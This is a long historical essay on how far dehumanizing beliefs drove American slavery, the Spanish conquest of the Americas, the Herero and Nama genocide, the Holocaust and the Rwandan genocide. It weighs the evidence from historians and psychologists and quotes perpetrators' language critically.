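In 1855, a Missouri court tried an enslaved teenager named Celia for killing her owner, Robert Newsom, who had raped her repeatedly since buying her at about fourteen. State law made it a crime to force "any woman" into sex, and her lawyers argued that she had a right to defend herself. The judge refused to tell the jury that "any woman" could include a slave. The jury convicted her of murder, and the state hanged her that December. The court treated her as capable of criminal intent but gave no legal weight to her refusal to have sex with Newsom.

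### What owners relied on and feared

Enslaved people worked as carpenters, blacksmiths, cooks, nurses and boat pilots, and some directed the labour of others. Jefferson acknowledged that many had learned skilled trades. An owner who left a forge to an enslaved blacksmith depended on the man's judgment and memory every day, even if he read in *De Bow's Review* that Black people were mentally inferior.

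Owners also feared what those abilities might lead to. In 1829 David Walker, a free black man living in Boston, published an *Appeal* that urged enslaved people to resist. Copies reached North Carolina, and in the 1830–31 session its legislators banned teaching slaves to read or write. They wrote in the act that such teaching "has a tendency to excite dissatisfaction in their minds". They exempted "the use of figures", presumably because an enslaved worker who could count was useful. The legislators evidently expected slaves to understand an argument against slavery and act on it.

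Jefferson thought a slave revolt might be just. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he imagined a war between masters and slaves and wrote that God had "no attribute which can take side with us in such a contest". He hoped that emancipation would instead come with the masters' consent.

Owners' threats are perhaps the best evidence that they believed enslaved people could grieve. Owners commonly controlled people by threatening to sell them, or their children, to a distant buyer. Such a threat works only on someone who expects to suffer from the separation for a long time.

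### How enslaved people thought their owners saw them

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838, described in his *Narrative* of 1845 how slaveholders treated slaves both as livestock and as people who could learn. When an owner died, appraisers valued the slaves together with the horses, sheep and pigs, "all holding the same rank in the scale of being". But when Douglass was a boy in Baltimore and Sophia Auld began teaching him to read, her husband Hugh stopped her, saying that learning would "forever unfit him to be a slave". The objection implied that Douglass was able to learn, and he concluded from it that white power depended on keeping slaves ignorant.

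Douglass also answered the claim that slaves felt little sorrow. He was astonished to meet Northerners who took slaves' singing as a sign of contentment, since in his experience slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

In his 1852 speech on the Fourth of July, Frederick Douglass refused to argue that slaves were human, because he said Southern legislators had already conceded it. He said that Virginia could execute a black man for seventy-two crimes but a white man for only two, and he took this as an admission that the slave was "a moral, intellectual, and responsible being". He made the same argument about the laws against teaching slaves to read, since no such laws existed for cattle.

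In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs described her owner's sexual coercion. He told her that she was his property and must submit to his will in everything, but he also treated her as a person to be persuaded, frightened and corrupted. When he caught her teaching herself to write, he began slipping her notes, and when she said she couldn't read them, he read them to her. He also promised her a house of her own.

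Most people who wrote such books had escaped and were writing for readers they hoped to win over, so their experiences may not be typical. William Wells Brown, who had also escaped, said in 1847 that slavery "never can be represented". Johnson, in *Slavery*, connects this remark with how much of slavery's history others have forced out of memory. Still, Auld's objection to enslaved people learning to read closely matches the reason North Carolina's legislators gave for their ban, and those legislators had no wish to help abolitionists.

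### The dispute among historians

Winthrop Jordan argued in *White Over Black* (1968) that American colonists did not really think Africans were beasts, because if they had, they would have punished sex between whites and blacks as bestiality. In an essay for *Boston Review* (2017), the historian Walter Johnson extended this kind of argument to slavery as a whole. Slavery, he wrote, "depended upon the human capacities of enslaved people". Owners profited from enslaved people's intelligence and used their desires and fears to control them. Even in torture and rape, Johnson argued, owners wanted a conscious victim who would register their power.

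Johnson also dislikes the word "dehumanized" because it suggests that enslaved people lost their humanity and that historians must prove they kept it. This is a good objection to using the word to describe slavery's effect on its victims, but it is irrelevant to what owners believed. On that question, the historian Manisha Sinha agrees with him that slaveholders exploited human capacities, and adds that slavery's defenders liked to compare enslavement to the domestication of animals.

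Davis concedes a good deal to Johnson's side, though he is sometimes placed on the opposite one. He tells of an overseer who said in 1856 that he would mind killing a black man no more than a dog. Did people like him literally see slaves as only animals? Davis's answer is "clearly no", except perhaps in extreme cases and for brief periods. He thinks whites saw "animalized humans", people who supposedly lacked the reason and morality that deserve respect. Whites could also think of themselves as rational and self-disciplined by projecting their own animal impulses onto slaves. The overseer's remark fits this account, since he said that killing a slave would not trouble him but did not say whether slaves could think or suffer.

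Smith takes the animal comparisons more literally. *Dehumanization, Essentialism, and Moral Psychology* lists slavery among the forms of violence that people have been motivated to commit partly because they saw others as subhuman. In *Less Than Human* (2011), he draws on Morgan Godwyn, a clergyman who had served in Virginia and Barbados. Godwyn reported in 1680 that planters had told him Africans looked like men but were not. This is some of the best evidence for literal belief. But Godwyn was campaigning to baptize slaves, and many planters feared that baptism would give slaves a claim to freedom, so they had a motive to say that Africans had no souls to save. Godwyn replied by asking how people who were not human could learn trades, read and manage business, as planters saw them do every day.

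The philosopher Edouard Machery offers a general account that doesn't require owners to mistake slaves for another species. He argues that people give others moral standing because they seem capable of agency or experience, and that those who deny their victims these capacities disregard them when deciding what is permissible. Jefferson's remark about grief expresses the kind of belief that could have this effect. A man who was reluctant to separate a mother from her child might find it easier if he thought her grief would soon pass.

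Johnson's evidence refutes the claim that owners had to overlook slaves' minds before they could exploit them. It is weaker evidence against Davis and Machery, because an owner could depend on a blacksmith's intelligence and still persuade himself that the man felt little when his daughter was sold. Owners had to recognize slaves' skill and fear to profit from slavery, but they didn't need to give the same attention to grief once a sale was complete.

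## What part did dehumanization play in colonial conquest?

European colonizers called the people they conquered children, savages and beasts, and used these descriptions to justify ruling them and taking their land. Bruneau and Kteily list colonization among the acts that dehumanization has made easier. But Spaniards kept forcing Indigenous Americans to work after the pope and the crown had recognized them as free human beings. In German South West Africa, officers who all looked down on Africans disagreed about whether to exterminate them.

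### *Sublimis Deus*

In the 1530s, priests in Spain's American colonies complained to Rome that colonists were enslaving Indigenous people and calling them subhuman to justify it. Pope Paul III replied in June 1537 with *Sublimis Deus*, a bull (formal decree). He reasoned that God made human beings for eternal life, which nobody can reach without faith, and would not set them a goal without giving them the means to reach it. Anyone with a human nature must therefore be able to receive the faith. Paul declared the Indians "true men" and forbade Christians to take their liberty or property, even if they never converted.

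The colonists' own claims are less clear. In an older translation of the bull on the Catholic website New Advent, they treated the Indians as "dumb brutes created for our service" and claimed that the Indians were incapable of receiving the faith. In a recent translation by John-Charles Duffy and Benjamin Phillips, their pretext was only that the Indians did not have the faith. Only the first pretext denies a mental capacity. Paul was also reporting his opponents' views second-hand and blaming them on the devil, so his bull is weak evidence of what colonists believed.

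A companion decree threatened enslavers with excommunication, but Paul annulled it a year later under pressure from the Spanish government, which left the bull without a penalty. Doctrine of Discovery's *On the Papal Bull, Sublimis Deus*, an article on a campaigning website, adds that Indians could hope at most to be "free" under Spanish domination. Spain's New Laws of 1542 made them legally free and provided for the gradual end of the *encomienda*, a grant that let a colonist demand labour or tribute from Indigenous communities. After colonists in Peru rebelled, Charles V abandoned the plan to end the *encomienda*.

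### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

In April 1550, Charles halted new conquests while a panel of theologians and officials considered whether they were just. The two speakers were Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had never visited the Americas, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had arrived there in 1502. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, both wanted to spread Christianity but disagreed about whether Spain could use war to do it.

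The panel met in August and September 1550 and again the following spring. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023), in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, explain that Sepúlveda answered a summary of Las Casas's speech, which he had not heard. Las Casas then wrote twelve replies.

Sepúlveda had already given his opinion of Indian reason in *Democrates Alter*, a dialogue of 1544 excerpted in Columbia College's *The New World*. He adopted Aristotle's theory of the natural slave and argued that more prudent people may use force to rule less prudent people who refuse to obey. He thought the Indians as inferior to Spaniards "as children to adults, or women to men", and added that he might even compare them with apes. He called them *homunculi*, or half-men.

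Mexico was an obvious difficulty for Sepúlveda, because its people had cities, trade and elected kings. His replies left almost no achievement that could count against his view. He argued that skilled crafts prove nothing, since birds and spiders also make things that humans can't imitate. He said cities and commerce showed only that the Mexicans were "not bears or monkeys and are not totally lacking in reason". He even treated their obedience to their kings as proof that they were born to serve, because they could have chosen a freer government whenever a king died.

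But Sepúlveda did not think the Indians were literally animals. His comparison of them with women and children implies a difference of degree, and he wanted them to listen to preachers, which would be pointless if they couldn't understand what they heard. He also argued that conquest would stop human sacrifice, cannibalism and idolatry. A person could accept that argument and support the war while believing that Indians reasoned as well as Spaniards.

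Las Casas answered that Sepúlveda had misread Aristotle, who described more than one kind of barbarian. He said the Indians were barbarians only because they spoke a foreign language. He called them "intelligent and quick-witted", praised their laws, and noted how quickly they had learned writing, music, grammar and logic from missionaries. The Romans had once considered the Spaniards savage too, and Las Casas asked whether Rome should therefore have divided Sepúlveda's ancestors among tyrants and worked them to death in the mines.

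He also accused Sepúlveda of defending a robbery that had already taken place. In his account, men who had grown rich from the conquest "prevailed upon him to compose his treatise" to excuse their plunder and killing. He was Sepúlveda's opponent, but the dates partly support his accusation. Cortés had conquered Mexico more than twenty years before Sepúlveda wrote *Democrates Alter*, so the book cannot have caused that conquest. Its underlying idea could still have played a part, since Spaniards had used Aristotle to defend enslaving Indians as early as 1512.

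Las Casas did not treat Indians as equals in every respect. According to a textbook published by Macmillan, his side portrayed them as rational but innocent children who needed protection and teaching. In his replies he also compared them to guileless sheep. He had once recommended bringing enslaved Africans to the colonies to spare the Indians, a proposal he later regretted.

The panel that heard Las Casas and Sepúlveda gave no collective verdict, and both men claimed to have won. The law moved closer to Las Casas's position. The authorities refused to let Sepúlveda print *Democrates Alter* in Spain, and in 1573 Philip II issued ordinances that replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification" and told expeditions to prefer peaceful methods. Practice changed much less. The National Library of Medicine's *AD 1537* lists tribute, labour drafts and land grants among the official means Spaniards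 still used to subjugate Native peoples. In the 1570s, the viceroy of Peru organized a labour draft that sent thousands of Andean men to the silver mines at Potosí, and officials could force these men to work there even while regarding them as rational Christians.

### Settlers in South West Africa

Germany claimed South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1884. An estimated 70,000 to 80,000 Herero and 15,000 to 20,000 Nama lived there towards the end of the century (Zimmerer, 2024, *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*). Theodor Leutwein, the first governor, wanted to turn Africans into a "black working class" under German settlers. Settlers cheated Africans and murdered and raped some of them, and Herero communities lost more and more of their land.

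By 1889, Germans were already writing about Africans with contempt. *The Herero genocide* (Gewald, 2003) quotes the head of the Herero mission, who told Chancellor Bismarck that year that a treaty with the Herero chief was worth no more than one with "a small child" and recommended sending at least 400 soldiers and two artillery batteries instead. The comparison denied the chief's agency and gave Germany an excuse to ignore its agreements.

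In 1896, eight years before the war of 1904, the officer Victor Franke described some African prisoners as having "chimpansee-like long limbs". German violence had already begun. German troops had just defeated the people Franke was describing, and in 1893 soldiers had attacked the sleeping settlement of the Nama leader Hendrik Witbooi, who reported that they killed 10 men and 75 women and children.

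Franke's diary records that he had a Herero schoolteacher named Gustav beaten. When Gustav smiled and bowed, Franke had him locked to a pole in a crouching position, where Gustav sang hymns. Gewald thinks Franke wanted to teach Africans their place, an aim which assumes that they could understand what the punishment meant.

### War and extermination

The Herero rose in January 1904 and killed 123 Germans in their first raids. Samuel Maharero, their paramount chief, wrote to Leutwein that he had decided to fight after the Germans sent armed men to shoot him. Zimmerer says the Herero spared women, children and missionaries on their leaders' orders. But Germans heard that they had murdered and mutilated hundreds of people, including women and children, and began to talk of shooting the Herero "down to the very last man".

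Leutwein opposed this, partly on humanitarian grounds and partly because the colony needed the Herero as cattle breeders and labourers. But he still wanted them disarmed, confined to reservations and "politically dead". His case suggests that a low opinion of Africans could support exploitation without leading to extermination, and that the wish to exploit them could be a reason to keep them alive.

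Germany sent General Lothar von Trotha to take over the war. In August 1904 he defeated the Herero at the Waterberg, and his troops then pursued them into the Omaheke desert, where thousands died of thirst. On 2 October he issued the proclamation published as *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order*. He told the Herero to leave the country, offered rewards for their chiefs, and threatened to shoot any Herero found within the German frontier, adding, "I spare neither women nor children". In instructions to his own troops, he told them to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run away, and said he expected them to take no more male prisoners. Driving people back into the desert could still kill them, because it had little water.

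In this proclamation, Trotha accused the Herero of murder, theft, cowardice and mutilating wounded soldiers, but he did not call them animals. He also expected them to respond to threats and bribes. Elsewhere he described his policy as the use of "crass terrorism" and even cruelty. Nothing in these statements suggests that he thought the Herero had no minds. His words fit violence by someone who thinks his victims deserve it, combined with a plan to clear the country.

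Major Ludwig von Estorff, who led part of the pursuit, thought the Herero had "been punished enough". He called the policy "as foolish as it was cruel" and asked Trotha to show mercy, but Trotha refused. In Berlin, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow objected that the order was un-Christian and would ruin the colony's economy and damage Germany's reputation. Wilhelm II rescinded the order that December.

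The Nama had also risen in October 1904. The army put captured Herero and Nama, many of them women and children, in concentration camps and made them work for the government, the military and private companies. The best-known camp was on Shark Island, off the port of Lüderitz. By the colonial army's own count, about 7,700 prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907, or 45 per cent of those it held.

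Gewald estimates that at least 80 per cent of the Herero died in the war and the camps, or roughly 56,000 to 64,000 people based on Zimmerer's figures for the earlier population. Historians often estimate that about 10,000 Nama died, around half of their population. These totals are uncertain because nobody had taken a full census before the war. The colonial government took the survivors' land and opened it to white settlement. Germany officially recognized the killings as genocide in 2021.

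### Contempt before and after the killing

The contemptuous language clearly came before the war. It became more violent after the uprising, when Germans heard exaggerated reports of atrocities. The most striking animal comparison came afterwards, in the General Staff's official history of 1906–07. The history boasted that German troops had chased the Herero from one waterhole to the next "like wild animals harassed half to death in the hunt", and that the desert would complete "the annihilation of the Herero nation". From Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, we would expect such language from people excusing themselves, but the history presented the pursuit as an achievement, with little sign that its writers thought it needed an excuse.

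The language of debate in Berlin was more varied. On 17 March 1904, the socialist leader August Bebel told the Reichstag that the Herero were fighting a "justified liberation war", according to South African History Online's *German action in Herero Revolt is condemned in the Reichstag*. Like Las Casas, he used a Roman comparison. He likened the Herero to the Germans' ancestors who had fought Rome, which infuriated the colonial lobby, according to Jacobin's *When German Socialists Mobilized Against Genocide in Namibia* (2026).

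The Catholic politician Matthias Erzberger rejected the idea that Germans and Africans were enemies, but he called the native "the black child" and said that Germans should act as his guardian. The Deutsches Historisches Museum quotes this as an argument for a kind of patronage. The missionary had compared a chief to a child for a different purpose, to dismiss treaties and ask for troops, so we can infer little from the comparison alone about how a speaker wanted to treat Africans.

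Historians disagree about how much racial ideology contributed to the extermination. Isabel Hull, in *Absolute Destruction* (2005), explains it mainly through a German military culture in which only total victory was acceptable and which became more extreme when victory did not come. Zimmerer objects that she neglects the ideology that influenced Trotha, and that archival evidence shows the policy began independently of military setbacks. He also argues in *No German Sonderweg in 'Race Warfare'* (2024) that settlers could not have justified taking so much land without claiming that its owners were fundamentally unequal.

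That argument is convincing about land, but it doesn't explain why extermination began in 1904. Settlers had despised Africans for years, and Leutwein and Estorff belonged to the same colonial society as the men who carried out Trotha's policy. The uprising and Trotha's arrival explain the timing better. Orders from above probably mattered too. In 1900 Wilhelm had told troops leaving for China to show no mercy and take no prisoners, and Gewald notes that many soldiers who fought there later volunteered to fight the Herero. Trotha had also served in China.

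Racism may help explain why the limits that European armies accepted in wars with each other did not protect the Herero. Zimmerer points out that the Hague Convention's rules of war did not apply to colonial wars.

### People on display

Most Europeans and Americans never visited a colony, but many saw colonized people at fairs and zoos. In Germany, promoters called these shows *Völkerschauen*, or "displays of peoples". Gewald thinks most soldiers sent to South West Africa got their ideas of Africa from these shows and from vaudeville. This is plausible, though hard to prove for individual soldiers.

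In September 1906, the Bronx Zoo in New York exhibited Ota Benga, a young man from the Congo. Samuel Verner, a former missionary, had brought him to America to appear at the 1904 World's Fair in St Louis. The zoo's director, William Hornaday, put him in the monkey house, at times in a cage with an orangutan, and posted a sign giving his height and weight. Thousands of people came to look at him, and some jeered or poked him.

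A group of Black Baptist ministers protested at once. Their spokesman, James Gordon, who ran an orphanage in Brooklyn, said that Black Americans were "worthy of being considered human beings, with souls". He also objected that the display promoted Darwin's theory, which he considered un-Christian. The mayor refused to meet the ministers, and Hornaday defended the display as an ethnological exhibit.

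*The New York Times* sided with the zoo. Its editorial called it absurd to complain about Benga's "imagined humiliation and degradation", and described pygmies as "very low in the human scale". This is a much clearer denial of experience than anything in Trotha's order, because the writer doubted that Benga could feel what the ministers said he felt. Benga resisted his keepers and threatened people who tormented him, which gave the public reason to think he could.

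Hornaday stopped showing Benga in the cage after the protests, but crowds still followed Benga around the grounds. Benga moved to Gordon's orphanage at the end of the month. He later worked in a tobacco factory in Lynchburg, Virginia, and killed himself in 1916.

### Traces of the "savage"

A century later, the psychologists Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam (2010) used indirect measures of association in *Afterimages of savages* to test whether people still linked such groups with animals and children. Participants associated people from traditional societies with both more readily than they did people from modern, industrialized ones. They also attributed fewer uniquely human qualities to people from traditional societies.

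The pattern closely resembles the colonial stereotype. But the link with animals, like the association between Black Americans and apes, need not reflect a belief about anyone's mind. Films and magazines that show traditional peoples living among animals could produce the link. The result for uniquely human qualities is closer to a judgment about minds, though the York objection may apply to it. The link with children could make people protective, condescending or both, as it did in the arguments of Las Casas's supporters and Erzberger.

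## What part did dehumanization play in the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide?

Propagandists in Germany and Rwanda compared their victims to vermin for years before mass killing began. But when investigators later questioned the killers, most talked about orders, fear and pressure from other men. Many German shooters were also badly shaken by what they had done, which is hard to explain if propaganda had convinced them that their victims were less than human.

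### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, tested whether Nazi propaganda described Jews less and less as thinking, feeling beings in the years before the Holocaust. There should be a steady decline if denying people's minds prepares others to kill them, but no steady trend if it matters little. They used the German Propaganda Archive, a collection of posters, pamphlets, speeches, books and articles in English translation.

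Mere, who did not yet know what the study was testing, read every document and copied out the passages about Jews, including those where terms such as "international finance" evidently meant Jews. She collected 57,011 words from 140 works published between November 1927 and April 1945. The researchers then used software to count words from a list of 326 mental-state terms. Words such as "plan" and "think" counted as agency, and words such as "hurt" and "enjoy" as experience.

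They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces in the east went from limited shootings to killing Jewish civilians indiscriminately. For each kind of word, they fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

share of words = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (months since the start) + *b*₂ × (1 from July 1941, otherwise 0) + *b*₃ × (months since July 1941)

Here *b*₁ is the trend before the killing, *b*₂ is any sudden jump when it began, and *b*₃ is the change in trend afterwards. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on 36,391 words that did not concern Jews, taken from the same works.

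| | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Experience: trend before July 1941 | −0.004 (*p* = 0.032) | +0.01 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Agency: trend before July 1941 | −0.002 (*p* = 0.23) | +0.01 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Experience: jump in July 1941 | +0.32 (*p* = 0.22) | −0.20 (*p* = 0.40) |
| Agency: jump in July 1941 | +0.47 (*p* = 0.04) | +0.45 (*p* = 0.036) |
| Experience: change in trend afterwards | +0.009 (*p* = 0.24) | −0.02 (*p* = 0.03) |
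| Agency: change in trend afterwards | +0.01 (*p* = 0.064) | −0.02 (*p* = 0.008) |

Words for feeling became rarer in passages about Jews before the Holocaust but more common in the other passages. Growing hostility doesn't seem to explain the decline, because words for negative emotions showed no trend. Words about health, purity and death became more common. J. Weekly, which interviewed Landry, quotes a typical passage from a 1939 book saying that Jewry "grows like weeds" and infests the blood of humanity.

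But the decline was small. If the figures are percentages, as this software normally reports, it was about seven fewer experience words per thousand over almost fourteen years, with a margin of error from about two to thirteen. Only 30 of the 164 months before July 1941 had enough text to analyse, compared with 28 of the 46 months from then on, so a few unusual pamphlets could have produced much of the trend. Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than conclusive, partly for this reason.

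They also conclude that propagandists credited Jews with more agency once the killing had begun. The jump in July 1941 is poor evidence for this, because it was almost as large in passages that had nothing to do with Jews. The particular words are more informative. In passages about Jews, "plans", "goal", "evil", "hatred" and "sadistic" became more common, and "love", "benevolent" and "honor" became rarer. These changes fit the image of a cunning enemy, as does an increase in words about threats.

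Word counts are a crude measure even of what a text claims. "The Jew hates the German" and "the German hates the Jew" add equally to the total, although only the first attributes hatred to Jews. A sentence denying that Jews have honour adds a word for experience, just as a sentence praising their honour would. Inferring beliefs from the text is harder still, because propagandists wrote for effect, and in 1943 they had a motive to blame Jews for a war that Germany was losing. The study shows at most how the image of Jews changed in surviving propaganda, not whether readers accepted that image or whether those who did were more willing to kill.

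### The shooting units and the move to gas

In the second half of 1941, SS and police units shot hundreds of thousands of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union, usually at close range and beside open pits. Many of the shooters drank heavily, and some broke down. In August, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched the shooting of about a hundred prisoners near Minsk. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the senior SS officer in the area, said after the war that he had told Himmler at the scene the shooters were finished for the rest of their lives.

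Himmler asked Arthur Nebe, who commanded one of the units, to find a method of killing that would be easier on the men. In September Nebe tested explosives and engine exhaust on psychiatric patients, and by the end of the year the SS was using vans to gas people with engine exhaust. But in May 1942 August Becker, who inspected the vans, reported that unloading the bodies was still doing the men serious psychological harm.

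The shooters' distress was one of several reasons for the change from shooting to gassing. The regime had been gassing disabled Germans since early 1940, and staff from that programme later ran the extermination camps at Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka. Gas chambers also allowed a small number of Germans to kill many more people, away from public view.

Still, Himmler would not have needed a method that was easier on the killers if eight years of state propaganda had removed their inhibitions. A defender of the causal claim could reply that blood and screaming sicken people whatever they believe, just as a slaughterhouse would. This is a fair point about physical disgust, but it is less convincing about the shooters who found women and children especially hard to kill, since a child's body is no more disgusting than a man's.

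Himmler talked about the victims in incompatible ways. In April 1943 he told SS officers that antisemitism was the same as delousing. That October, at Posen, he praised SS leaders for having remained "decent" while enduring the sight of hundreds of corpses, which implies that killing people was harder to endure than delousing. Two days later he told Nazi party leaders that he had ordered the killing of children too because he did not want them to grow up and take revenge, so he was crediting them with memory, loyalty and the ability to plan.

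Franz Stangl, the commandant of Treblinka, described something closer to mind denial. In 1971 he told the journalist Gitta Sereny that he had rarely seen the prisoners as individuals and had thought of them as "cargo". He said this began when he first saw the pits full of bodies at the camp, so by his account this way of thinking did not prepare him for the job. When Sereny asked why the guards had humiliated people they were about to kill, Stangl answered that it was to condition the men who had to do the killing. This is a different motive from the desire for power that Lang saw in camp guards.

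### Reserve Police Battalion 101

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, is the best-known study of German shooters. It draws on statements that 210 members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 gave to prosecutors in Hamburg in the 1960s. The battalion's men, about 500 in all, were mostly middle-aged, and many were working-class. They had grown up before the Nazis came to power. They shot at least 38,000 Jews in Poland and put 45,000 more on trains to Treblinka.

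In July 1942, the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, received orders to kill the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów. He wept as he told his men about the orders on the morning of 13 July, and he offered to excuse any of the older ones who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward, and others asked to stop or slipped away once the shooting started. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to shoot avoided doing so. The rest killed about 1,500 people in a day. They returned to barracks shaken and angry, ate little, drank heavily, and did not want to talk about it.

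Trapp did not punish the men who refused, which was not unusual. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) notes that researchers studying more than a century of mass killings have found few perpetrators who killed only because they would otherwise have been killed themselves. Browning thought the policemen at Józefów mainly wanted to avoid looking weak or leaving an unpleasant job to their comrades. Deference to authority and hopes of promotion also mattered. Those who refused usually said they were too weak to shoot, rather than that the shooting was wrong, and so avoided criticizing the others.

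Two of Browning's cases show that the men could respond differently to recognizing their victims as people. One policeman talked to a mother and daughter he was about to shoot, learned that they were Germans from Kassel, and decided to take no further part. Another, who shot only children, used his understanding of what they needed as an excuse. He said he had eased his conscience by reasoning that the man next to him was shooting their mothers and that the children could not live without them.

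Browning also argued that war and years of racist propaganda had put Jews outside the group of people to whom the policemen felt they owed anything. He thought this made it easier for the policemen to conform, because a comrade's disapproval mattered more to them than a Jewish stranger's life. Excluding people from that group does not require denying that they have minds.

Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but argued that ordinary Germans killed because they held a violent form of antisemitism and believed that Jews deserved to die. He distrusted what the policemen told prosecutors, with some reason, since under German law a man who admitted killing from racial hatred was more likely to be convicted of murder. Their silence about antisemitism is therefore weak evidence of their motives. Their actions at Józefów are better evidence, and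 they count against the idea that most of the men were eager to kill when they arrived. But we can't tell from those actions how many supported the policy while disliking the work of carrying it out.

### What "inyenzi" meant

In Rwanda, Hutu propagandists called Tutsi *inyenzi* (cockroaches) and *inzoka* (snakes). The word *inyenzi*, often cited as a plain example of dehumanization, also had a military meaning. In the early 1960s, armed Tutsi exiles who had fled a Hutu revolution raided Rwanda from neighbouring countries, often at night. Rwandans called these fighters *inyenzi*, and by some accounts the fighters used the name themselves. After a raid in December 1963, Hutu officials and militias killed thousands of Tutsi civilians who had stayed in the country.

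In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a new force of mostly Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. Hutu extremists called the rebels "cockroaches", the word used for Tutsi raiders in the 1960s, and then increasingly used it for all Tutsi. In 1993 the extremist newspaper *Kangura* wrote that "a cockroach cannot give birth to a butterfly", meaning that the raiders' children were bound to be as dangerous as their parents.

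The philosopher Lynne Tirrell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that such words "train potential participants to dehumanize their targets". The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The San Diego Mosque Attack and the Dehumanization Behind Violence* (2026) draws on her work to argue that each casual use gave people a little more permission to treat their neighbours as vermin. By 1994, on this account, killing a neighbour needed almost no justification because the community had already given permission.

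This may be right about how the word spread, but it leaves open what listeners understood by it. A man who heard of inyenzi in the next village could have thought of vermin, enemy soldiers, or both. These ideas have opposite implications for mind, since cockroaches can't conspire but an infiltrator posing as a farmer has to be clever and disciplined. The ambiguity probably helped propagandists, because it let them describe the murder of unarmed families as a battle.

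The word is also a poor explanation of the genocide's timing, because Rwandans had known it for thirty years by 1994. The invasion was much more recent, and so was the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana on 6 April 1994, after which Hutu hardliners took over the state and began the genocide. They and their followers killed at least 500,000 people in about three months.

### Hate radio

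Many accounts of the Rwandan genocide blame the radio station Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which people close to the regime's hardliners founded in 1993. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to "the voice of God". An international court later convicted two radio journalists of inciting genocide.

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to estimate the effect of RTLM's broadcasts. Hills block FM signals, so some villages could receive the station while otherwise similar villages could not. He compared the two groups, measuring violence by the number of people prosecuted for it, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the violence, to the broadcasts. He also found that the station increased militia violence in villages near those with reception,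 and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

His estimate depends on hills having affected violence only by blocking the signal, once he had allowed for other differences between villages, and on people having listened where they could. An article that FIRE, an American free-speech organization, helped to publicize questions whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the genocide. United Nations figures put radio ownership in Rwanda at under 10 per cent in 1994, though people often listened together. Reception may therefore be a poor guide to who heard the broadcasts.

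Even if the 10 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't measure the effect of dehumanization. In a draft of the same study, Yanagizawa (2009) treated the broadcasts as a public signal about what people stood to gain or lose from violence. A listener might have learned that the government supported the killing, that others were joining in, or that refusing would be dangerous, without changing his opinion of Tutsi minds.

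In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus doubted that radio was the main cause of the genocide. Some of the earliest violence occurred in the most mountageous regions, where reception should have been worst. He also searched transcripts of 34 broadcasts for inflammatory words, including "inyenzi". These words were most frequent and virulent after early May, when most of the victims were already dead. Only four of the transcripts definitely came from the worst month of killing, so the station may have broadcast more incitement then than he could find.

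Straus accepts that RTLM led directly to some attacks, mostly around the capital, by announcing victims' names and hiding places. He also thinks it strengthened local hardliners by showing who held power. His conclusion is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than it first appears. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* noted in 2011 that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of the radio's effect cannot disprove Straus's argument that broadcasts mattered only within a wider setting of violence. Ten per cent of the violence is a great deal of human harm, but the other 90 per cent needs another explanation.

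### What convicted killers said

In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 men, chosen at random in fifteen Rwandan prisons, who had confessed to taking part in the genocide and been sentenced. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, whether at home, in a bar, at a market or at a public meeting. The reasons they gave were fear of other Hutu, obedience, fear of the RPF, revenge, anger, the hope of loot or land, and personal rivalries.

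None of the men Straus interviewed named radio as the most important reason they took part in the genocide. When he asked directly whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent said no. The 15 per cent who said yes had committed more violence on average and were more likely to have led others. Those who listened to RTLM had more negative views of Tutsi, though they may have chosen the station because it suited opinions they already held. In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), his book based on the interviews, Straus reports that most of the men described friendly relations with Tutsi neighbours before 1994.

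Prisoners have reason to blame orders and threats, and these men were speaking eight years after the events. Asking a man about radio does not reveal what he thought of his victims. Still, they had already confessed and been sentenced, so they had less to gain from lying than Browning's policemen did. Both groups described much the same process, in which a few committed men and officials drew in a larger number who had not planned to kill.

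Some Rwandan killers did describe mind denial. The journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed a group of friends who had hunted Tutsi in the marshes south of Kigali. One of them, Pio, said that when they found a Tutsi, they no longer saw a person "sharing similar thoughts and feelings". But Pio was describing a hunt already under way, which fits the sociologist Aliza Luft's view that killers' perceptions change as they kill.

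### Stanton's stages

Gregory Stanton, who founded the campaigning organization Genocide Watch, proposed an influential model in the 1990s that divides genocide into stages. The original eight were classification, symbolization, dehumanization, organization, polarization, preparation, extermination and denial. He later added discrimination and persecution, and he says several stages can occur at once. In his account, dehumanization prepares people to overcome "the normal human revulsion against murder".

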